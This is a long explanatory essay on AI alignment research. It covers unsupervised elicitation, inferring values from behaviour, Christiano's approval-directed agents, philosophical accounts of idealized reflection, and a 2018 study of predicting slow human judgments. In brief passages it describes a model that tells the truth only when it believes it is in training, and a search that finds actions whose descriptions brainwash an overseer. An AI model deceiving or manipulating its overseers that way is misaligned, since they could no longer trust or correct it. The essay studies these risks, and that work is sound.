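Other researchers have experimented on language models with a method called contrast-consistent search. The model reads each claim twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". The method then searches the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it reads, for a direction along which the two versions get confident and opposite scores. Truth should have this property, so the method can search for it without labels, but other features have the property too. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues describe in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) how earlier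 researchers found that the method could instead pick out whether a character in the prompt agreed with the claim, which is close to what a human simulator would report.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. The method matched or exceeded human supervision in realistic settings. It did much better than human labels at identifying an author's gender from a writing sample, a task at which language models far surpass people. An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained without human labels performed about as well as its human-supervised counterpart. These results are good evidence that models contain useful concepts that don't depend on raters' answers.

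Canavan and colleagues tested methods of this kind on deliberately difficult data. They also tested training on easy questions in the hope that it carries over to hard ones, which was ARC's starting point with the vault. In one test, the model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, most methods' accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by less than five points. On a set of political statements, nearly every method tracked political leaning more closely than factual accuracy, even when the prompt asked for accuracy.

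Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths problems with claims about what society ought to do, for which they wanted the methods to give uncertain answers. The answers were about as confident on these claims as on the maths. This is worrying for anyone who hopes to read reflective judgments out of a model, because the model may have no settled answer to many questions about values. The experiments used Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which are much less capable than the best models of 2026, and did not test methods that retrain the whole model. The findings therefore don't contradict the result with Claude, but none of the methods tested was reliable.

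*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) keeps the flawed ratings and tells the model about the flaw. Each training example includes a description of its evaluator, and when people later use the model, the prompt describes an ideal evaluator instead. In one experiment, a model had to say whether a user's addition was right. It earned 1 point for catching a wrong sum and k points for approving it, where k measured how much the evaluator liked agreement. During training, k ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the prompt stated its value. When the researchers then set k to zero in the prompt, the model judged 73.8% of sums correctly on average, against 51.5% for a model trained without the descriptions. Three of the nine training runs barely improved.

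This success may come partly from the range of k. Whenever k was below 1, catching a wrong sum still earned more reward than approving it, so the model had examples of rewarded honesty to generalize from. A second experiment trained a model only on politically slanted responses. Describing the slant raised its score for even-handedness from 49.8% to 64.8%, but the same model scored 82% before this training. The method also requires developers to know how their raters err. A developer who didn't know that raters miss legal deadlines could not include that in the description.

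Harris and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding that a stronger model trained on a weaker model's labels was right more often if it had first trained on unlabelled material related to the task. This supports Davis's hope that a model already familiar with a subject will find the subject easier to learn than the labeller's mistakes.

Christiano returned to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he writes that developers have only very crude tools for controlling how models generalize, and he estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman. ARC now hopes to explain how a network produces its answers precisely enough to predict its behavior in new situations. Such an explanation might reveal, for example, that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. Christiano gives ARC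 about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. A recent ARC contest concerns simple, untrained networks with random weights.

### Opposite values behind the same choices

The diamond's location is a fact that a label can get right or wrong, but it is harder to say what a correct label for values would be. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it.

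Armstrong and Mindermann use two functions to describe a person. The reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to every action in every situation, and represents what the person values. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, π, which fixes what the person does in each situation. The planner contains all of the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits the person's behaviour if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that an AI already knows π completely, so it can predict every choice the person will make. For prediction, this is the most favourable case for the ordering claim.

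Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner produces π when given R. This is true because one possible planner ignores R and always produces π. Even perfect knowledge of what someone does is therefore compatible with every possible set of values.

A more interesting alternative reverses everything. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

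(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

Opposite values combined with opposite errors produce exactly the same behaviour.

Suppose the rater is choosing between two answers about deposits, a confident one that gives the wrong deadline and a hesitant one that is correct. She picks the confident answer when she has a minute to decide and the correct one when she has an hour. Each row of the table gives an explanation that fits both choices.

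| What she values | How she chooses | Choice in a minute | Choice in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer +1, confident answer −1 | Lower value in a minute, higher value in an hour | Confident | Correct |
| Correct answer −1, confident answer +1 | Higher value in a minute, lower value in an hour | Confident | Correct |
| Confident answer +1 in a minute, correct answer +1 in an hour, otherwise 0 | Always the higher value | Confident | Correct |
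| Both answers 0 | By fixed habit | Confident | Correct |

The ordinary explanation is that she cares about accuracy and haste misleads her. The reversed explanation is that she likes confident answers, and an hour's study leads her to pick the answer she likes less. Both of her choices are consistent with the reversed explanation, though it sounds absurd. If she had spent the hour with a persuasive salesman instead of the statute, and had changed her mind about a purchase, many people would find the reversed explanation more natural.

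When explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest doesn't help here. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Two minus signs add almost nothing to that length, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. Pairs in which the rater never errs, or values nothing, are among the simplest, because a program that produces her behaviour needs only a few more instructions to produce them.

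A realistic pair should be longer, since it also has to specify the strength of every bias. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of that bias would have to explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They conjecture that realistic pairs are longer, and support this with informal arguments. The reversal doesn't depend on this conjecture, and needs only a programming language in which a minus sign adds little to a program's length.

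A wrong guess could have severe consequences. For any policy an AI adopts, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour would give the AI at least half the worst possible loss.

The theorem is less of an obstacle to inferring reflective judgments than to inferring values, however, because a complete policy π already includes what a person would say under better conditions. An AI with access to π could predict which answer the rater would pick after an hour with the statute and what she would buy after an hour with the salesman. But π doesn't show that the statute improves her judgment and the salesman distorts it. Somebody has to supply that premise, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. In practice, developers also have only a small sample of π, most of it quick ratings, so they need evidence about other conditions as well as a reason to trust some conditions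 more than others.

### Evidence that could separate values from errors

People constantly judge each other's behaviour to be irrational, and they often agree on these judgments. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions which they did not learn from observation alone. Developers could use these assumptions, but would need different ones for different kinds of evidence.

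The simplest evidence comes from asking the same person to rate the same item twice. Her rating is her reflective judgment s plus the target gap, which has a systematic part b and a random part e that averages zero. If the random errors on the two occasions are independent and equally variable, half the average squared difference between the two ratings is the variance of e. Independence requires that she doesn't just repeat her first rating from memory. The comparison can't measure b, because s and b are the same both times and cancel out. For example, a rater who overlooks an incorrect deadline today will probably overlook it again next week, and the difference between her ratings won't show that error.

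Changing the conditions under which a rater answers can reveal her systematic error, b. If she answers 8 within a minute and 5 after reading the statute, the three-point difference estimates b, provided the slower judgment is better. Researchers collected paired fast and slow judgments in 2018 with this in mind.

More thought doesn't always bring people closer to a stable view. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study of the Allais paradox, in which many people choose between gambles in a way that violates a standard axiom of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after the researchers argued for one answer. They might have come to understand the problem better, or they might have deferred to the researchers. To test for deference, developers could present the arguments in a different order or have someone argue for the opposite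 answer. If people still reached the same view, deference would be a less likely explanation.

Stated regrets don't require a second rating. A tenant who waited sixty days to complain might write that she should never have trusted the chatbot. To use such remarks, developers have to assume that people regret mistakes and not just bad luck. Someone who turned down overpriced insurance and then had a fire will probably regret the decision, even if it was sensible. Developers also have to assume that people discover their mistakes. If the landlord returns the deposit on day 25, the tenant never learns that the deadline was wrong. A system that learned only from regrets would learn to avoid only the errors that people notice. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people are partly blind to their own biases, which makes regrets an incomplete record even of errors with visible results.

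Ordinary text in which people discuss their own and other people's mistakes provides much more evidence. Psychology books explain how a confident tone misleads readers, and newspapers print corrections. A language model trained on such text also learns many of the assumptions people share about what counts as an error. The AI in the theorem starts from behaviour and simplicity alone, but a language model can use these shared assumptions to treat the reversed explanation of the rater's choices as absurd, for the same reasons people do. This is probably the best reply to the theorem for someone who shares Barnett's optimism.

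The reply assumes that the rater would endorse what people write about mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that psychologists discovered many biases only recently, so most older writing leaves them out. They also cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. A model might learn the average writer's idea of a mistake and apply it to a rater who disagrees. It might also learn what counts as a mistake without using that information. The maths problems in the tests by Canavan and colleagues had correct answers, but a character's opinion still shifted the methods' results away from them.

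Armstrong later proposed a way to combine people's judgments with their views about those judgments. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* describes a plan that starts with "partial preferences", simple comparisons tied to the mental model a person was using at the time. The plan then sorts these preferences into levels and combines them from the top down, revising the procedure after each level. If a rater did not want a confident tone to sway her, that wish would affect how much weight her quick ratings get. The commentary compares this approach to early image recognition, in which researchers designed features by hand, and cites the "bitter lesson" that general learning methods tend to overtake such designs. Armstrong's plan also needs the normative assumption that people's views about their judgments should take priority over the judgments themselves.

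For the deposit rater, these kinds of evidence would probably agree, because she lowers her score after reading the statute and a tenant who relied on the answer would regret it. For the theme-park visitor, they could conflict, because people have argued sensibly both for judging a day by how it felt and for judging it by how one remembers it. Even if developers could predict both of his verdicts perfectly, they still wouldn't know which one to use.

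## Christiano's proposal to predict approval after long consideration

Developers could aim at the considered judgment from the outset, instead of collecting quick ratings and hoping to correct them later. Christiano's essay *Approval directed agents*, published on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment, describes a design of this kind with a human overseer called Hugh and an AI agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action "if he considered it at length", then takes the action with the highest estimate. Hugh doesn't actually have to rate anything. In the deposit case, Arthur would estimate how the rater would score each possible answer after a few hours with the statute, so the answer with the sixty-day deadline would get a 5 and lose to a correct one.

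Discussions of AI risk usually concern agents with goals, which choose whatever they expect to produce the best outcome. Arthur instead chooses based on what Hugh would think of the action itself, so it can't use any insight that Hugh would fail to appreciate. In chess, it would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, even if it could find better ones. Christiano's remedy is to imagine Hugh with more resources. Since the rating is hypothetical, Hugh can have hours for every decision, powerful computers, many assistants and the benefit of hindsight. He can also rate much smaller steps, such as which line of play to explore next, and many well-judged steps might add up to better chess than he could play himself.

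Christiano expected any failures of this design to be mild. If the imagined Hugh were apathetic and rated actions superficially, Arthur would do careless work and someone would soon notice. An agent with the wrong goal, however, has a reason to hide the mistake. The deposit answer is a difficult case for this argument because a superficial Hugh would approve the sixty-day deadline, and Arthur would give it to tenants in an answer that doesn't look careless.

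A follow-up, Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, explains why Hugh should rate actions rather than whole futures. Judging a future that might span billions of years would require him to learn more than humanity yet knows and settle what kind of society he wants to live in. He needs to know only what the AI knows to judge an action well enough to guide the AI. For example, if an AI must pick one of two boxes, one of which contains a diamond, Hugh only has to work out which box is more likely to contain it, given the AI's evidence.

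This makes the reflective judgment a much less ambitious target, but it is still demanding when the AI knows a great deal. In the case of the vault with the hacked camera, a Hugh who knew everything the AI knew would know about the theft. Christiano treats it as an open question whether people with AI assistants could ever understand everything their AI systems understand.

### Three ways to define approval

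Arthur's program would need some definition of what Hugh would say, and the Arbital essay considers three definitions, for machines with different abilities. The easiest case is a machine that understands ordinary language. Developers could ask it how good Hugh would judge an action to be, on a scale from 0 to 1, if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. To use a wiser overseer, they would only have to describe one. Language models can now take such a question directly. "A few hours" is also much more definite than "wiser", which hairyfigment complained nobody had specified. But the model's reply is a prediction that nobody has checked, and it might reflect how people write about considered opinions more than what Hugh would conclude.

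A machine at the other extreme can assign probabilities only to perfectly precise statements, such as that a certain program produces a certain output. Developers would have to write down Hugh's reflection as a mathematical object, including Hugh himself and everything he does while he thinks. Christiano had tried to do this. He was hesitant about his attempts but encouraged that anyone could make any progress on the problem.

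The third machine learns only from labelled examples. Hugh rates some actions whenever he likes, including ones Arthur took long ago. Arthur fits a model to these ratings and takes the action with the highest predicted rating. Christiano writes that if Arthur is clever enough, it will eventually learn that "approval" refers to whatever Hugh is going to enter. The definition therefore no longer requires Hugh to consider an action "at length". If he enters an 8 after a minute's reading, 8 is the correct prediction, as it is for an ordinary reward model.

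Christiano was less comfortable with this version than with the other two and wouldn't have used it where the stakes were high. But he saw one advantage over an agent that maximizes its total reward, which is that Arthur picks each action for the rating that action would get and so has no reason to influence Hugh's later ratings. In a later note, he wrote that he now thought it possible to design for AI systems that learn almost everything from data, and that learning from examples fit them most closely. The version that depends on real ratings therefore matters most for current methods.

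Developers who use this approach can still aim at reflective judgments, but people have to spend time making those judgments. At a minute each, 10,000 ratings take about 167 hours. At three hours each, they take 30,000 hours, or about fifteen years of full-time work for one person. A developer with a fixed budget can therefore collect far fewer considered labels than quick ones.

Even a perfectly considered rating can mislead an agent that knows less than the rater. In Christiano's example, Arthur, the agent, thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh, the rater, would know for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives a 1 to the best action and a 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives. If Hugh's ratings instead reflect the stakes, with 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for a fatal one and 0.995 for staying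 put, driving still has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur stays put. A label that records only which answer the rater preferred on reflection would also leave out the stakes.

### How long Hugh should think

Christiano preferred a few hours of thought to a few centuries. In the Arbital essay, he warns that people might reach unexpected conclusions if they kept thinking about a question for centuries. Long thinking could change the thinker's priorities, as could discovering that he exists only inside someone's thought experiment. He might come to care less about the real world, or decide that he is living in a simulation. Christiano saw this as a severe problem for one of his earlier proposals, which relied on a far longer process of reflection that he calls "truly outlandish". A few hours at one's own desk under normal conditions makes such changes less likely, and is also easier to predict.

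If Hugh has to produce real labels, he has limited time to consider each question. In the Arbital follow-up's scenario, people spend about a week on a question with the help of existing AI systems. The follow-up leaves open whether a week would make them informed enough.

Whoever sets the time limit also decides which changes of mind Arthur takes into account. A few hours is plenty for a statute on deposits but not enough to learn the medicine behind a treatment plan, and people who change their minds about religion or eating meat often take years. Someone who considers such a change the best thinking they ever did would not want an AI to go by what they would have said after a few hours.

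One critic of the proposal argued that Arthur would have to learn or be given an account of what "at length" means and a model of Hugh as he is now, and that this is about as hard as inferring Hugh's values from his behaviour. A defender answered that Arthur only needs to imitate the approval Hugh would express after reflection, and that mistakes would make Arthur less useful but not dangerous. The first part of that answer assumes that somebody has already collected considered ratings. Christiano concedes that defining reflection is a tricky philosophical problem. The quiet desk doesn't settle what counts as reflection, because Hugh might sit there and read the statute, telephone a lawyer or consult a chatbot that steers him towards its own answer.

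The other main objection is that a search for actions a person would approve of also finds actions that merely persuade him to approve. One reader imagined developers with a complete scan of Hugh's brain, who describe every possible action to a simulated copy of him and carry out the one he rates highest. With enough actions to choose from, the highest-rated one might be an action whose description brainwashes the copy. Another reader pointed out that the harm would come from describing the action, not from carrying it out. That narrows the problem, but the follow-up essay accepts that a search could select actions that distort a person's judgment as soon as he looks at them. It also reports that some researchers consider this fatal to the whole approach.

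The problem in Yudkowsky's item 20 still applies when the rater takes longer to decide. Extra time reduces errors that come from haste, so a system can search further before it finds one. But it could make raters more vulnerable to persuasion, because a misleading argument may need an hour to convince someone.

Christiano's answer was to apply the same rule inside Arthur, so that Arthur takes only reasoning steps Hugh would approve of. Hugh would not approve of a step that looks for ways to fool him, so Arthur would never come across the brainwashing description. A sceptic replied that this only moves Hugh's errors down a level, since he can misjudge the inner steps too. The objection seems right unless Hugh is more capable than the process that proposes the steps. In his later work on iterated amplification, Christiano tried to meet that condition by making the overseer and the AI more capable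 together.

Christiano worried much less about whether Arthur could predict Hugh at all. He thought an AI that couldn't would probably also be well below human level at acting in the world. In his view, even a weak AI could learn that Hugh dislikes actions that take control away from him, and Hugh would approve of Arthur asking when it was unsure. His argument rested on plausibility, and he had no measurements of how well any system predicted considered judgments.

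### Whether reflection has a single outcome

Arthur's rule assumes that there is a fact about what Hugh would say after long thought. Philosophers had already debated a similar assumption about what is good for a person. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the usual reason for looking beyond a person's actual desires. A woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible, and marrying him would do her no good.

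The philosopher Peter Railton therefore defined a person's good by what an informed version of that person would want. Something is good for you if you would want your actual self to desire it, were you fully rational and fully informed (Zhuang 2025, *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*). Railton's example is Lonnie, who feels ill and wants milk. A fully informed Lonnie knows that clear liquids would help, so he would want the actual Lonnie to want those instead. The definition mentions both selves because their needs differ. The informed Lonnie doesn't need a medical textbook, but he might well want the actual Lonnie to read one. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, notes that the view appeals partly because it ties people's good to their own motives, which helps explain why they care about it.

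Lonnie's mistake is like the deposit rater's, in that one fact corrects it and nobody doubts the result. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable when someone has to choose between whole ways of living. The informed self would have to know what each life is like from the inside, and the writer gwern's outline of the argument, *Against utilitarianism*, distinguishes two ways it might find out. It could live the lives one after another and remember them all, but a person who remembers life as a concert pianist can't experience a remote village the way someone who has never left it does. Or it could forget each life before starting the next. It would then judge each life in ignorance of the others, and its verdicts might conflict, with no way to resolve the conflict. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's diagnosis that full information removes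 limitations that shape what we are able to value.

The outline replies that Sobel demands a judge who never errs, which nobody demands of ordinary decisions. One commenter observed that anyone can tell a day with a good book from a day of beatings by angry baboons. Another suggested that if some informed versions of a person prefer one life and some prefer another, the two lives are incomparable, just as some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. These replies are sensible and save the theory from absurdity, but they would be less help to Arthur, which has to take one action or the other.

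Rosati (1995) asks whether we can judge lives from any standpoint other than those of the lives themselves. Norlin (1995), in a review of the article, notes that choosing between licorice and peach ice cream is easy and doesn't change your tastes. It is harder to choose between a life of close attention to other people and a life of determined obtuseness, because you are choosing which sensibilities to develop, and you normally have to be a certain kind of person to appreciate either life. Rosati thinks an adviser who fully appreciated both would be so changeable that it would have no settled character from which to prefer one. Norlin thinks this doesn't prove that no such adviser could exist.

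Rosati's other objection is that people may not care about what their informed selves care about. Your informed self needs empathy to understand how much it hurts your friends when you list their faults. If you have no empathy, its advice may not move you. Zhuang gives a milder case, in which David feels nothing for music but would love it if he knew more. An AI that bought him a festival ticket because of that prediction would be acting on a preference he doesn't have yet.

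Norlin points out that these arguments apply only to *full* information, and that Rosati might accept an account based on everything the person is capable of knowing. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) similarly defends the preferences people can form from accurate information and careful judgment, rather than those they would have with complete information and unlimited mental powers. Christiano's proposal makes the same kind of compromise by giving the person a few hours at a desk to think. This keeps the adviser recognizable, but somebody must decide how much information is enough. Fumagalli allows the amount to vary with the person and the choice.

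### Extrapolating everyone at once

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, asked the question for humanity as a whole. He started, as Christiano later did, with an example of two boxes and a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds the diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in a clear sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and "had grown up farther together", and then act where those wishes agree.

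Yudkowsky didn't assume that the extrapolation would always give one answer. Fred comes from invented islands where nobody has heard of AI. He would need years of education before he could say what code he would write for a safe AI, and he could come out of it with any of several designs. Yudkowsky called this kind of unpredictability *spread*. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when a person would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is today. Fred's wish for box B is a short distance away because he would agree with it at once. If the distance were long, he would find his own wish incomprehensible. Yudkowsky described the three measures as ad hoc and expected to replace them.

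They lead to a cautious rule that the AI needs more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. An 80% chance that our remote future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't follow, might justify protecting today's cheesecakes, but not filling people's lives with them. A strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity can outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. If spread and muddle grow too large, the AI leaves the problem pending, calls a programmer or shuts itself down.

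Yudkowsky's formula includes extrapolating people's wishes in the way they wish them to be extrapolated, which raises the question of how anyone chooses the method. Carlsmith took this up in 2021, writing about the view that you should value whatever an idealized version of you would value. He imagines a successor of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. It urges him to give up a world of happy puppies for one full of tiny mirrored machines, which compute something it can't explain to him. He has no obvious way to tell whether this being has discovered something precious or gone wrong.

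One of his more ordinary examples is a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to him. If he reads it while reflecting, he will end up an egoist who is glad to have read it. If he doesn't, he will remain an altruist who thinks he avoided brainwashing. More facts don't help, since he already knows what the book would do.

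Carlsmith could let his present attitudes decide which method of reflection to trust, but they may conflict, and some people would choose methods that left them permanently deceived. Or he could use the method that his idealized self would choose. That is circular, like using the best voting procedure to choose the best voting procedure, and if the process turned him into a fanatic, he would then approve of it. Longer thinking doesn't end the regress, because even if ten copies of him had a thousand years to check every step, he would still wonder why not a hundred copies and a billion years. He has to stop somewhere, and his choice of where to stop is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described.

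### The same arguments in a different order

An invented example shows how a person could reach two different conclusions without making a mistake. The theme-park visitor would rate his day at 3 if he went by how it felt, with all the queues, and at 8 if he went by how he remembers it. At first he weights the two equally, which gives a rating of 5.5. One friend argues that only the feeling should count, because the visitor lived through those hours in the queue. Another argues that only the memory should count, because the day is over and he will keep the memory for decades.

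Suppose w is the weight he gives to how the day felt, and his rating is 3w + 8(1 − w). The first friend argues for w = 1 and the second for w = 0. Each argument moves w halfway towards its conclusion, unless that conclusion is more than 0.6 away from his current w, in which case he ignores it.

| | "Feeling" argument first | "Memory" argument first |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on feeling at the start | 0.5 | 0.5 |
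| After the first argument | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After the second argument | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Rating after hearing both once | 4.25 | 6.75 |
| Rating after many repetitions of both | about 3 | about 8 |

Whichever argument he hears first moves him far enough that the other no longer convinces him. In both columns he has the same facts and has heard the same two arguments, and nobody has manipulated him. He can listen to the opposing friend again without changing his mind. Both 3 and 8 therefore qualify as his reflective judgment.

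Order matters because the effect of an argument depends on the view he already holds. If each friend pushed him by a fixed amount, he would end up with the same view in either order. Carlsmith suspects that the formation of real values does depend on order, as when someone falls in love with an admirer of the Stoics, moves to another state and starts reading Seneca. Researchers can measure how far people's views move in organized discussion, but measuring them before and after one discussion can't show whether a different order would have led to different views.

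Longer reflection increases the disagreement in this model. The two ratings are 2.5 points apart after one hearing of each argument and 5 points apart after many. This somewhat supports Christiano's preference for a few hours, but the visitor behaves differently with other numbers. If he were willing to consider conclusions up to 0.8 away, each friend would change his mind back in turn, so he would never settle and his rating would depend on who had spoken last.

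Suppose Arthur is planning the visitor's next day out and thinks either order is equally likely. Its estimate for the theme park is 5.5, the average of 3 and 8. A museum would get a 5 in either case, so Arthur books the theme park. It would handle uncertainty about a fact, such as whether it will rain, the same way. But there is no fact about which visitor is the real one, and neither would give the park a 5.5. Yudkowsky's rule would treat the two ratings as spread and leave the choice to the visitor.

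### Agreement across procedures

The natural reply is that most decisions don't require reflection to have a single outcome. Both versions of the visitor would give a 1 to a day in a dentist's waiting room, so Arthur can rule that out without settling how to judge a day. The deposit rater would lower her score whether she read the statute before or after talking to a colleague. Carlsmith makes the same point about himself. His possible idealized selves may disagree about a lot, but none he finds plausible wants to torture cats or spend its life eating bricks, so he can be confident that doing either would be a mistake.

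Nearly all reasonable ways of reflecting may agree on much of what matters for safety. In a follow-up essay, Christiano considers an AI that wonders whether to take its user's brain apart to learn his preferences more exactly. The AI wouldn't need great intelligence to see that the user would disapprove, and his answer would hardly depend on whether he thought about it for an hour or a week. Reasonable ways of reflecting probably also agree on the conduct that Carlsmith asks of safe systems, such as following instructions and not seizing power. If developers need only these judgments, they have a smaller and better-defined target than everything people would conclude about how to live.

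It depends, though, on which ways of reflecting count as reasonable. If we exclude the salesman, the egoist novel and the friend who talks only about memories, agreement is easy to find, but whoever chooses what to exclude has already settled much of the question. Agreement can also be misleading. Carlsmith suggests that an idea might be so contagious that every version of him would adopt it on the way to full information, and their agreement would then be no evidence that it was right.

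People's reflections are also likely to agree least on the options a powerful system would find. They converge on waiting rooms and wrong deadlines partly because these are familiar. A system searching for the highest-rated future would find options more like the mirrored machines, on which two equally careful people, or the same person on two different paths, could easily disagree. One reader of Carlsmith's argument proposed moving in small steps, with the person approving each step before taking the next. The reader thought this would fix the most obvious problems and then leave the hard choices between ideals, which are roughly the choices Yudkowsky's rule of caution would postpone.

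Some choices can't be put off. If the visitor has only one free Saturday, waiting would use it up, and he might rate a day spent doing nothing lower than either the park or the museum. Arthur could ask him, as both Christiano and Yudkowsky would want. But to explain why it was asking, Arthur would have to describe the two ways of judging a day, and the one it described first might influence his answer.

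## The 2018 attempt to predict slow judgments from fast ones

An agent like Arthur is only as good as its predictions of what people would say after long thought. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) ran an early direct test of whether a machine could learn to make such predictions. They worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and at Ought, an organisation that looked for ways to use machine learning in deliberation. They gave volunteers a few seconds to answer each question, then several minutes to answer it again, and tried to predict the slow answers from data that consisted mostly of fast ones. Their algorithms did only modestly better than a constant guess, and the researchers judged their data poorly suited to the test. They also measured how badly someone who knew every correct answer would predict what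 people conclude after thinking.

### The price of a slow label

Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* says a single considered label could take five hours of research and deliberation. Evans's slides for a 2017 talk, *Predicting Slow Judgment*, describe the ideal target as what a person would conclude after about five days.

At recent prices, slow judgments cost far more than quick ones. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports that crowd workers paid about $12 an hour labelled TikTok comments for hate speech at about 8.3 cents per label. Five hours of their time would cost $60, as much as about 700 quick labels. Recruiters offer civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour to help train AI systems, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, which relays a Bloomberg report. At that rate, one five-hour judgment costs as much as about 24,000 quick labels.

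Evans and colleagues hoped to predict slow judgments from many fast ones and only a few slow ones. Websites collect fast judgments for free whenever someone clicks on or likes a video. A student who judges a lecture after thirty seconds will keep her judgment if the lecture is inaudible, but will change it if the lecture is fluent but full of errors and she checks the sources. A model that learned to tell these cases apart could rely on the fast judgment in the first case and correct it in the second.

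The aim came partly from Christiano's idea of approval-directed agents. Evans warned in the talk that a system optimized for easily collected signals, such as quick judgments or advertising revenue, would "ultimately diverge" from what people want on reflection.

### Two tasks against the clock

One task was Fermi estimation, which means working out a rough figure from general knowledge. Without being allowed to look anything up, volunteers gave the probability that a statement was true, for example that a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. They had 15 seconds for a first answer, another 60 to revise it, and another 180 to reach the slow answer, for a total of at most four and a quarter minutes.

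In the other task, volunteers judged statements by American politicians and journalists, such as Mitt Romney's claim that as governor of Massachusetts he had cut the state's government, not merely slowed its growth. People could search the web, and they had 30 seconds, then 90 more, then 360 more, or eight minutes in all. The researchers took the verdicts of the fact-checking website PolitiFact as correct, though Evans pointed out that these are also expert judgments and that some are wrong.

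The estimation task produced 18,577 judgments from 619 people, and the political task produced 7,974 from 594. In a pilot, the researchers paid crowd workers but struggled to design a payment that rewarded honest effort without tempting people to look up the answers. For the main study, they recruited volunteers on social media who wanted to get better at judging probabilities and were probably more careful than typical paid raters.

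### Predicting the hidden answers

The algorithms had to predict a particular person's slow answer to a particular question. In an example from Evans's talk, Alice starts at 50% on Romney's claim and ends at 0%, while Bob starts at 55% and ends at 70%. A good algorithm would predict 0% for Alice and 70% for Bob, whether or not the claim was true.

The researchers set some slow answers aside as a test. To imitate a developer who can't afford many slow labels, they also removed slow answers from the training data. In the most severe version, only 3% of person-question pairs kept a slow answer. For each slow answer in the test, they deleted the same person's middle answer to that question and, four times out of five, the fast answer too. An algorithm therefore usually had to predict the slow answer from other people's answers to the question and the person's answers to other questions.

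The table gives the mean squared error of several predictions, with probabilities written as numbers from 0 to 1. Lower is better.

| Prediction of the slow answer | Estimation | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Best algorithm, no slow training answers removed | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Best algorithm, 3% of slow training answers kept | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| The true answer, with full confidence | 0.216 | 0.242 |
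| The average response, given the true answer | 0.111 | 0.112 |

Taking square roots converts the errors to percentage points. The constant guess of 50% was typically off by 37 points. The best algorithm reduced this to 31 points on estimation questions but only to 35 on political statements.

With nearly all the slow training answers removed, the best algorithm kept about two thirds of its advantage over the constant guess. The researchers had hoped for this result, but the slow answers in this study were so close to the fast ones that either could replace the other. In the deposit case, fast ratings would be a much poorer substitute.

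The method with the lowest errors was a regression that pooled everyone's answers to a question and estimated how they would change with more time. It used no information about who was answering or what the question said, so it can't make useful predictions for a question nobody has answered yet. An agent choosing among new actions would face such questions constantly. Neural networks designed to learn about individual people and questions barely beat the constant guess on estimation.

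### Predicting the truth and predicting the person

The last two rows of the table are for models that had access to the correct answers, which Evans and colleagues called clairvoyant models. One of them predicted that everybody would end up certain of the correct answer. It did far worse than always guessing 50%, because after several minutes of thought people were often still unsure and sometimes wrong.

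Suppose a statement is true and someone settles on a 70% probability that it is. A prediction of 100% has a squared error of 0.3², or 0.09, while a prediction of 50% has a squared error of 0.2², or 0.04. Predicting 100% gives the smaller error only for people who settle above 75%.

The published errors also make it possible to work out how confident people were on average. If a is the probability someone gives to the correct answer, then

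(1 − a)² − (a − 0.5)² = 0.75 − a.

On estimation questions, the two average errors differ by 0.216 − 0.138, or 0.078, so the average of a is about 0.67. For political statements it is about 0.65. So even when people took as long as they wanted, they gave the correct answer a probability of only about two thirds on average.

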